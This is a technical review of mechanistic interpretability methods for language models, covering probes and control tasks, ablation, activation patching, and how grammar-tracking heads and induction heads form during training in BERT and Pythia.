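# Linking the parts of a language model to what they do, and what the study of training adds

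## Model parts, behaviours and the basic experiments that link them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. Nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to complete a sentence, and looking at the weights does not reveal them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at turning them into algorithms a person can follow. In practice, a researcher picks one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and tries to link it to particular parts of the network.

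Attempts to link a network's parts to its behaviour go back to the 1980s, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). By the mid-2010s researchers were examining the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and finding some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. From 2016 to 2019 they favoured the probe, a small predictor that tests what a layer's activations contain. After the transformer architecture arrived in 2017, researchers began to visualise attention patterns and to debate whether the visualisations explained anything. Work on image networks in 2020 popularised the idea of a circuit, a few connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers soon looked for circuits in language models, at first by hand and later with automated search. By mid-2024 they were applying sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite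 activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, to models with billions of parameters.

### One token's path through a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the question of why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have", even though the nearest noun is plural.

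The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose for simplicity that "Impressionists" is a single token. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns it into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every later layer adds to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

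$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its MLP block.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up what it collects:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)\cdot(h_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

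The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. The scaling constant $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern. A head that put most of its weight on "report" could copy the information that the noun is singular to the position where the model predicts the verb.

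An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons compares the residual stream with a learned pattern and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For the puzzle above, the relevant quantity is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have".

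All these components add to the same stream, so the logits are also a sum, with one term from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP block. A normalisation step rescales the stream before the final multiplication, so this split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component contributes directly to the logit of "has". However, this direct contribution can badly understate a component's importance. An early head might add information to the stream that the subject is singular, for a later head to use, while adding nothing directly to the logit of "has".

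### Four questions about a behaviour

A researcher who says that a certain head explains the choice of "has" could be answering any of these questions:

- Which parts matter? Perhaps the model gives "have" when two particular heads stop working, and hardly changes when any other head does.
- What do those parts represent? Their output might stand for the grammatical number of the subject, or merely for the identity of the word "report".
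- What procedure do they carry out? "Agree with the first noun" and "agree with the subject" both give "has" here. They part ways on "After the concert the reports".
- Why did training produce them? The heads may have formed because agreement makes the next word easier to predict, or they may have formed for some other job and come in useful later.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. We can know that a head matters without knowing what it represents, and two networks can represent the same thing but use it in different computations. The philosophical account of mechanisms that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka draw on requires parts, operations and organisation together, so a list of important heads falls well short of it. Most published tools provide evidence about where a behaviour happens and what information is present there. Evidence about procedures and origins is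 scarcer, so claims about them deserve closer scrutiny.

### Reading: attention patterns and probes

The easiest evidence to gather comes from observing a model without changing it. Attention patterns, the obvious place to start, show which words a head drew on but not how much it took from each. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the attention weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A head can put 90% of its attention on a word and still move almost nothing if the vector it copies from there is close to zero.

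Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. They collect activations from one layer for many sentences, label each sentence with a property such as the tense of its main verb, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier predicts well on new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer.

However, high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn a task that the model never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed what has become the standard check. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. The probe can solve this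 control task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising words.

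*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they fix one tag per word, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It also objects that a pure memoriser is the best possible solution to a control task. These are fair complaints about how the baseline is built. A larger limitation is that even a better control task would only test whether the probe had learned the task itself, not whether the model uses the information the probe found.

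A model can carry information that it almost certainly doesn't use, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting sentence vectors. For one network, their accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, and 50% for chance. Much of the information had come from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started other networks from random word vectors, one typical accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. The word vector for "walked" differs from the one for "walks", and nothing in particular about the training would remove that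 difference.

### Intervening: ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses something by removing it and measuring what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this to properties that probes can detect, removing information such as part of speech from the activations and measuring how much word prediction worsened. How well a probe could detect a property poorly predicted how much removing it worsened word prediction.

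The general form of the experiment is ablation. One can set a component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on some other input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect on any output $F$ (a logit, for instance) as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde o)) - F(o),$$

with $o$ the component's normal value, $\tilde o$ the replacement, and "do" marking that the experimenter imposes the value. The replacement matters. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a head that usually outputs a large constant vector may look vital only because later layers have never met its absence. An average is somewhat safer, and a value from another real input is usually safer still.

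Researchers often combine probing with ablation as a shortcut. They train a linear probe, delete the direction in activation space given by its weights, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the result is hard to interpret. In its example, a layer holds the same bit $y$ twice, as the pair $(y, y)$, and the probe happens to use the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered activations recovers $y$ perfectly. Performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result tests whether the model needs $y$, because the layer still contains it.

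Jiang found this pattern in a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by about a third, but a refitted probe still scored 100%. The remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions. Information stored in a non-linear form could still remain after the removal.

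Some dissociations between what a probe can read and what the model uses still look solid. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. A probe could decode nesting depth, but deleting the probe's depth directions had almost no effect. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to the opener it had to match, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. The attention result is convincing, but the null result for depth is weaker. By Jiang's reasoning, it would need a probe refitted after the deletion to fail to decode depth, and Sharma and colleagues found signs that the depth directions help to steer the attention.

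Larger models show the gap too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own True/False answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a word's broader category is often linearly decodable, but the directions involved only weakly control the model's predictions. Judging by the survey of Zhang and colleagues, researchers now use probes to rank candidate components and then test the candidates by intervention.

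### Activation patching

Ablating a head shows that the head does something, but a head may serve many purposes at once. Activation patching narrows the question by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual three runs:

1. The clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its activations.
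2. The corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the answer moves from "Paris" to "Rome".
3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean value.

If the third run's output moves back towards "Paris", the patched component carries information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are in English, ask for a location and are equally grammatical, so patching a component that handles only those shared features would not change the output.

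The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here "Paris" minus "Rome", rescaled into a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is $(2.5 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0) = 0.70$, so patching this one component closes 70% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

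The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because some heads consistently push against the right answer. A patch that restores the helpful heads but leaves these opposing heads in their corrupted state can overshoot the clean run. In the example, a patched value of 5.0 would give a score of 1.2. Restoring an opposing head alone can push the value below that of the corrupted run, and a patched value of −1.5 would give a score of −0.1. The scores of separate components also don't have to add up to 1, since components feed into one another.

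An intermediate score can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that only damages the model will lower its confidence in the wrong answer and so raise the logit difference. In the example, a patch that left "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely would score 0.2 without restoring any knowledge of Paris. They still prefer logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

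Patching also runs in the opposite direction, and the two directions test different things. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, known as denoising, asks whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, known as noising, asks whether the part is necessary to maintain it. (With the same formula, a score of 0.70 in a noising experiment means that 30% of the gap has gone.)

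Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. Suppose component C works only if it receives signals from both A and B. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so noising finds A. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising misses A because B's signal is enough, and denoising finds A because restoring it is enough. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables certain heads, backup heads take over part of their job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads took over about 70% of it, which made the disabled head look less than a third as important as it was.

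Sufficiency here is a weak claim, because restoring a late component's output also restores the results of the earlier steps that feed into it. In a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron as parts of the mechanism, but restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover the answer.

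Results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In early work on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, researchers added random noise to the subject's name and found a sharp peak of importance in certain MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda replaced the name with another real one and found a peak two to five times lower. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend replacing the name rather than adding noise.

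### Following the parts through training

The experiments so far all study a finished model. Explaining why it has those parts requires studying its training. A language model starts with random weights and processes text in batches. For each token, its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and researchers can probe, ablate and patch it like any other model. If a head forms at the same checkpoint where a behaviour appears, that suggests the two are linked, though many things change together in training. A stronger test is to change the training, for instance by withholding some of the data, and see whether the behaviour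 still develops.

The seed, which fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, also matters. Sharma and colleagues repeated their attention experiment with small transformers trained on subject–verb agreement, the same problem as in the example of the report about the Impressionists. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks, each trained from a different seed. The fourth had the same architecture and learned the task equally well, but it did not depend on that link in the same way. Researchers who study only one trained model therefore cannot tell which kind of network they have.

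Companies rarely publish checkpoints, so this research relies on a few public suites. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, that differ only in their random seeds. It also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of next-token predictors trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had processed by then. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

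Pythia originally had one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy and the timing of learning were similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked. Answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers, so models with the same score often answered different questions correctly.

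These models are small by present standards, and the OLMo series is closer to current ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that final weights alone are not enough to study how models develop, and *Olmo 3* (2025) releases every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data. Larger models are usually studied at more widely spaced checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models of up to 13 billion parameters, including OLMo and Pythia, at about 20 checkpoints each, spaced tens of billions of tokens apart. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart. A head that forms over five billion tokens would appear as a rising curve at Pythia's spacing, but as a single jump between two measurements at the wider spacing.

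## Attention heads that track grammar in BERT

Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, by hiding 15% of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. Its heads can therefore attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In 2019, several groups searched those 144 heads for signs of grammar.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports accuracies above 75% for attention heads that track particular grammatical relations. In one head, direct objects attended mainly to their verbs, and in another, articles attended to their nouns. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found specialized heads, but no single head recovered the structure of whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

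Finding heads whose attention matches grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT relies on those heads for grammar. In English, grammatically related words are often adjacent, so a head that attends to the neighboring word can appear to track grammar. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, but the candidates coincided with heads that attend to the previous or next word. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, reports that some heads identify grammatical relations better than position alone does, at least for direct objects. But even a head that tracks grammar could be a by-product of training and play no part in the model's predictions.

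Removing the specialised heads (ablation) does more damage than removing others, but this is only partial evidence that they are useful, because a trained network may have adapted to a head's presence without getting anything useful from it. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed the head in order to learn.

### A precedent in image networks

Image classifiers offer a case where the easily interpreted parts turned out to matter much less than they seemed to. Many of their neurons respond mostly to one class of picture, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with an index,

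$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

They then added the average index to the training loss to penalise or reward selectivity while the network learned. In one network, a penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, they cut selectivity about twentyfold, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy.

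So why do the neurons form at all? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger image network, ResNet-50, through training. In its early and middle layers, selectivity shot up during the first pass through the data and fell back over the next few. A strong penalty from the very start lowered final accuracy. The same penalty from the end of the first pass onwards made almost no difference. The selective neurons in those layers of a finished network are thus mostly a leftover. (In the last layers, which have to name the class, they stay important.)

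I would be more cautious about the claim that the early burst is essential.

A mild penalty from the start of training did no harm, but a very strong one acting on random weights could disrupt early learning for reasons that have little to do with selectivity. The same difficulty arises with BERT.

### From attention to a parse

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language. Matthew Leavitt, who worked on both image studies, was also on this team. They use the term "syntactic attention structure" for the tendency of heads to specialise in particular grammatical relations, and they needed a score to track it through training.

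They started from dependency parses, which link each word to the word it modifies, its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" and the parent of "nests" is "builds". For a word $i$, each head $h$ makes a guess at the grammatical partner, namely the word with the strongest attention link to $i$ in either direction:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\, \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji}).$$

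For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues kept the head that guessed best. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these heads identify, measured here on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. It shows how far grammatical links are visible in the attention patterns. The heads do not make a working parser, because picking the right head requires already knowing the type of relation.

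To measure grammatical behaviour, the researchers used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so chance is 50%.

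They also needed a definition of a sudden change. For a measure $f$ and a window of $\Delta$ steps, they place the break at

$$\arg\max_t\; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

the point where the curve speeds up most. Suppose UAS is 20% at step 15,000, 22% at step 20,000 and 45% at step 25,000. With a window of 5,000 steps, the value at step 20,000 is 23 − 2 = 21 points. The formula picks out some step on any curve, however smooth, so it dates a breakthrough without showing that there was one. For that one has to look at the curve.

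### Structure first, then grammar

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three seeds. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. During this fall, UAS first spiked, which they call the structure onset. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept dropping, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply, which they call the capabilities onset. The public MultiBERTs checkpoints are consistent with this order but are too widely spaced to confirm it.

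One event preceding another is only suggestive, so they intervened on training. They added a term to BERT's ordinary loss $L_{\text{MLM}}$:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}.$$

Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, as labelled by an automatic parser, and the maximum runs over every head in every layer. This term is the syntactic regulariser. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between a word and its parent, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Because $\gamma$ uses the strongest link in any head, moving that link to another head doesn't avoid the penalty.

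The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers briefly trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss, 100K | GLUE, 100K | BLiMP, 100K | Loss, 300K | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
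| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed both onsets and left BLiMP accuracy well below normal, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain because it is only about twice its standard error at either point. Promoting the structure throughout improved the loss early on but later made it much worse, with no gain in BLiMP accuracy at 100,000 steps.

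The third intervention attracted attention because it seemed to improve on ordinary training, but the improvement was small. A loss lower by 0.02 means about 2% more probability, on a geometric average, for each hidden token. Chen and colleagues also chose 3,000 steps from several settings because it gave the best loss at 100,000 steps, which biases the comparison in the intervention's favor. By 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

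### The competing strategy

The suppressed models' loss dropped suddenly near step 6,000, long before the structure onset in ordinary training, and for a while it was lower than the ordinary models' loss. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT can learn a different way of predicting words, and that it does so sooner when the grammatical heads are suppressed.

To identify this alternative, Chen and colleagues gave the models short excerpts of varying length with one token hidden. Under suppression, predictions improved first for the longest excerpts and then for progressively shorter ones. Attention also depended less on how near a word was. The researchers interpret this as a strategy based on the general content of a passage, closer to treating it as a bag of words. This interpretation is plausible, but it again relies partly on attention patterns, which are limited as evidence.

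Lifting the penalty at 3,000 steps made the structure onset earlier and larger. Lifting it during the alternative break, near 6,000 steps, produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it well after that did less damage, but the spike in UAS never came back. In these runs, BERT could not go through the alternative break first and the structure onset afterwards.

### Does the grammar depend on the heads?

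The training experiment is much better evidence than the 2019 observations. Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared by varying how long they suppressed it, and the jump in BLiMP scores consistently came after it appeared. If the two had coincided in training only by chance, we would expect some of these runs to separate them.

It is less clear what the penalty removed. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. They may have done badly on BLiMP because they lost local context of every kind. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured. A useful control would penalise attention to words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated, and test whether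 BLiMP scores fall as much.

Among the 25 finished MultiBERTs, UAS had no significant correlation with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy, so one can't use UAS to tell which of two ordinary BERTs has the better grammar. The heads could still produce the grammar. All 25 models came out of the same training procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model without the structure. In the promoted runs, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before UAS had levelled off, which suggests that a certain amount of the structure is enough and the rest makes little difference.

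"Necessary" is therefore a little too strong. The suppressed models still chose the right sentence in more than 60% of pairs, and by 300,000 steps they had nearly caught up on GLUE. The results suggest that BERT normally learns much of its grammar through attention to grammatical neighbours, or through something closely tied to it, and does worse when training suppresses that attention.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

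Researchers dispute whether such changes are really sudden. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abrupt gains in language models come from the way researchers score them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps where continuous ones show smooth, predictable change. They were mainly discussing improvement with model size, but the argument applies equally to improvement over training time.

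If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A plot of exact matches therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though $p$ increases steadily.

Chen and colleagues checked for this by replacing UAS with the average attention weight on the correct neighbour, and BLiMP accuracy with $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities for the right and wrong member of a pair. Both breaks remained. The second measure is a weaker check than it appears because it is continuous but not linear, so a steady rise in the log of $p/\bar p$ produces an S-shaped curve. The loss is better evidence, since it is continuous, has no threshold, and dropped steeply in the same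 window. The breaks also remained when the researchers plotted them against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. They acknowledge that different optimiser settings might smooth the breaks out.

Other work has found jumps that persist under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged that some discontinuities could be real.

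Averages can also hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where some seeds produce models with an ability and others don't, while the average over many seeds rises gradually. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which a smooth total loss hid breakthroughs in particular skills, visible only after splitting the loss by type of example. So both sharp and smooth curves need checking against a second measure. Even a real jump in behaviour may depend on gradual internal changes, which researchers try to capture with progress measures.

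### What happens in decoder models

Most current language models are decoders like Pythia, rather than models like BERT that fill in gaps in text. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), concluded that the two kinds of model tend to learn similar grammatical generalisations regardless of random seed. Researchers had also seen induction heads, one kind of attention head, form abruptly in decoders. But until recently, little work followed grammar together with the heads that track it.

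Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small decoders of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on five types of BLiMP pair every 100 steps. They separated pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", occurred word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase did not. In the 60-million-parameter models, accuracy reached 80% about 100 to 900 steps later on the unseen phrases than on the seen ones. Over the same period, attention from the critical word to the word that determines its form rose in a few heads, which differed between constructions. The log-probability margin between right and wrong sentences, a better continuous check than the ratio used for BERT, generally rose with accuracy. The total training loss fell smoothly, without the steep drop seen in BERT.

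Attention rising alongside accuracy is only a correlation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) intervened on decoder heads to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Their test sentences contain a distracting noun, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". A model passes a pair only if it prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. At step 512, every model passed fewer than 2% of the pairs. The median for the ten smaller models reached 96.9% by step 2,000 and ended at 91.7%.

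The heads responsible kept changing long after that. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number at first. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had taken over, and it stayed dominant to the end of training. In the finished model, setting this head, one of 128, to its average output removed 67% of the preference for the right verb. Swapping in its output from the sentence with a subject of the opposite number moved the preference 68% of the way to the other verb. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

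The number of neurons involved at the subject also generally fell after the behaviour had settled. The clear exceptions were the two Pythia-410M runs whose loss had spiked. For the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. Averaging out the circuit removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia. However, they chose its parts partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism.

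One result hints that the order seen in BERT, with internal structure appearing before behaviour, may hold here too. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a very large rise at step 512 in the part of Pythia-6.9B's activations that reflects sentence structure. At that step, Yao and colleagues' smaller models still failed almost every pair. However, the models compared differ in size, and a model may not use a signal that is strong in its activations.

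Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for the sparser one that replaces it. If so, the layer-15 heads would resemble the selective neurons in image networks, which are useful for learning but mostly unnecessary afterwards. The researchers intervened only on saved checkpoints, so their results don't show whether the later circuit needed the earlier one. Suppressing the layer-15 heads during training could test this by showing whether the layer-13 head still takes over.

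## Induction heads and learning from context

The grammar heads in BERT and Pythia handle particular constructions, and which heads handle them varies from run to run. Induction heads perform a task that arises in any kind of text. When a sequence of tokens starts to repeat, they predict that it will continue as it did before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads account for most of in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. It is well established that the heads copy repeated sequences, but whether they explain in-context learning depends heavily on how one measures it.

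### Copying in two steps

Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. C followed B last time, so C is a good guess for what comes next. With the positions numbered from 1 to 5, the model gets there like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 3 now holds "C" and also "the token before this was B".
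2. In a later layer, an induction head at position 5, which holds B, searches for a position marked "the token before this was B". It finds position 3, copies C from there and raises C's logit.

The induction head's $W_K$ reads what the previous-token head wrote, and its $W_Q$ reads the current token. Both heads are necessary because an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions being compared. Without the previous-token head, the position after the earlier B would hold no trace of B, so ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head passes on the position of the previous B and the induction head attends to the position after it, so even literal copying doesn't determine which circuit a model uses.

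They define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence that occurs twice in a row, where memorised phrases are no help. The head must attend to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and must raise that token's logit (copying). For a random sequence of $n$ tokens, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score as

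$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\,i-(n-1)},$$

the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Take A B C A B C, so $n = 3$. If position 4 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 2, position 5 puts 0.8 on position 3, and position 6 puts 0.7 on position 4, the score is 0.8.

The prefix-matching score measures only the attention pattern. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that did well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right place but don't promote the token there.

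### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, which means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average.

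"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 decoders of up to 13 billion parameters through training. In those with more than one layer, the gain from context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also fell faster for a stretch, leaving a visible bump in the curve, which is remarkable because the curve averages over every kind of token. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

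The predictions changed as one would expect if the models were using induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This is still a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. For the larger models they had only about 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step of the one before, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous. The window might also be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that help in-context learning.

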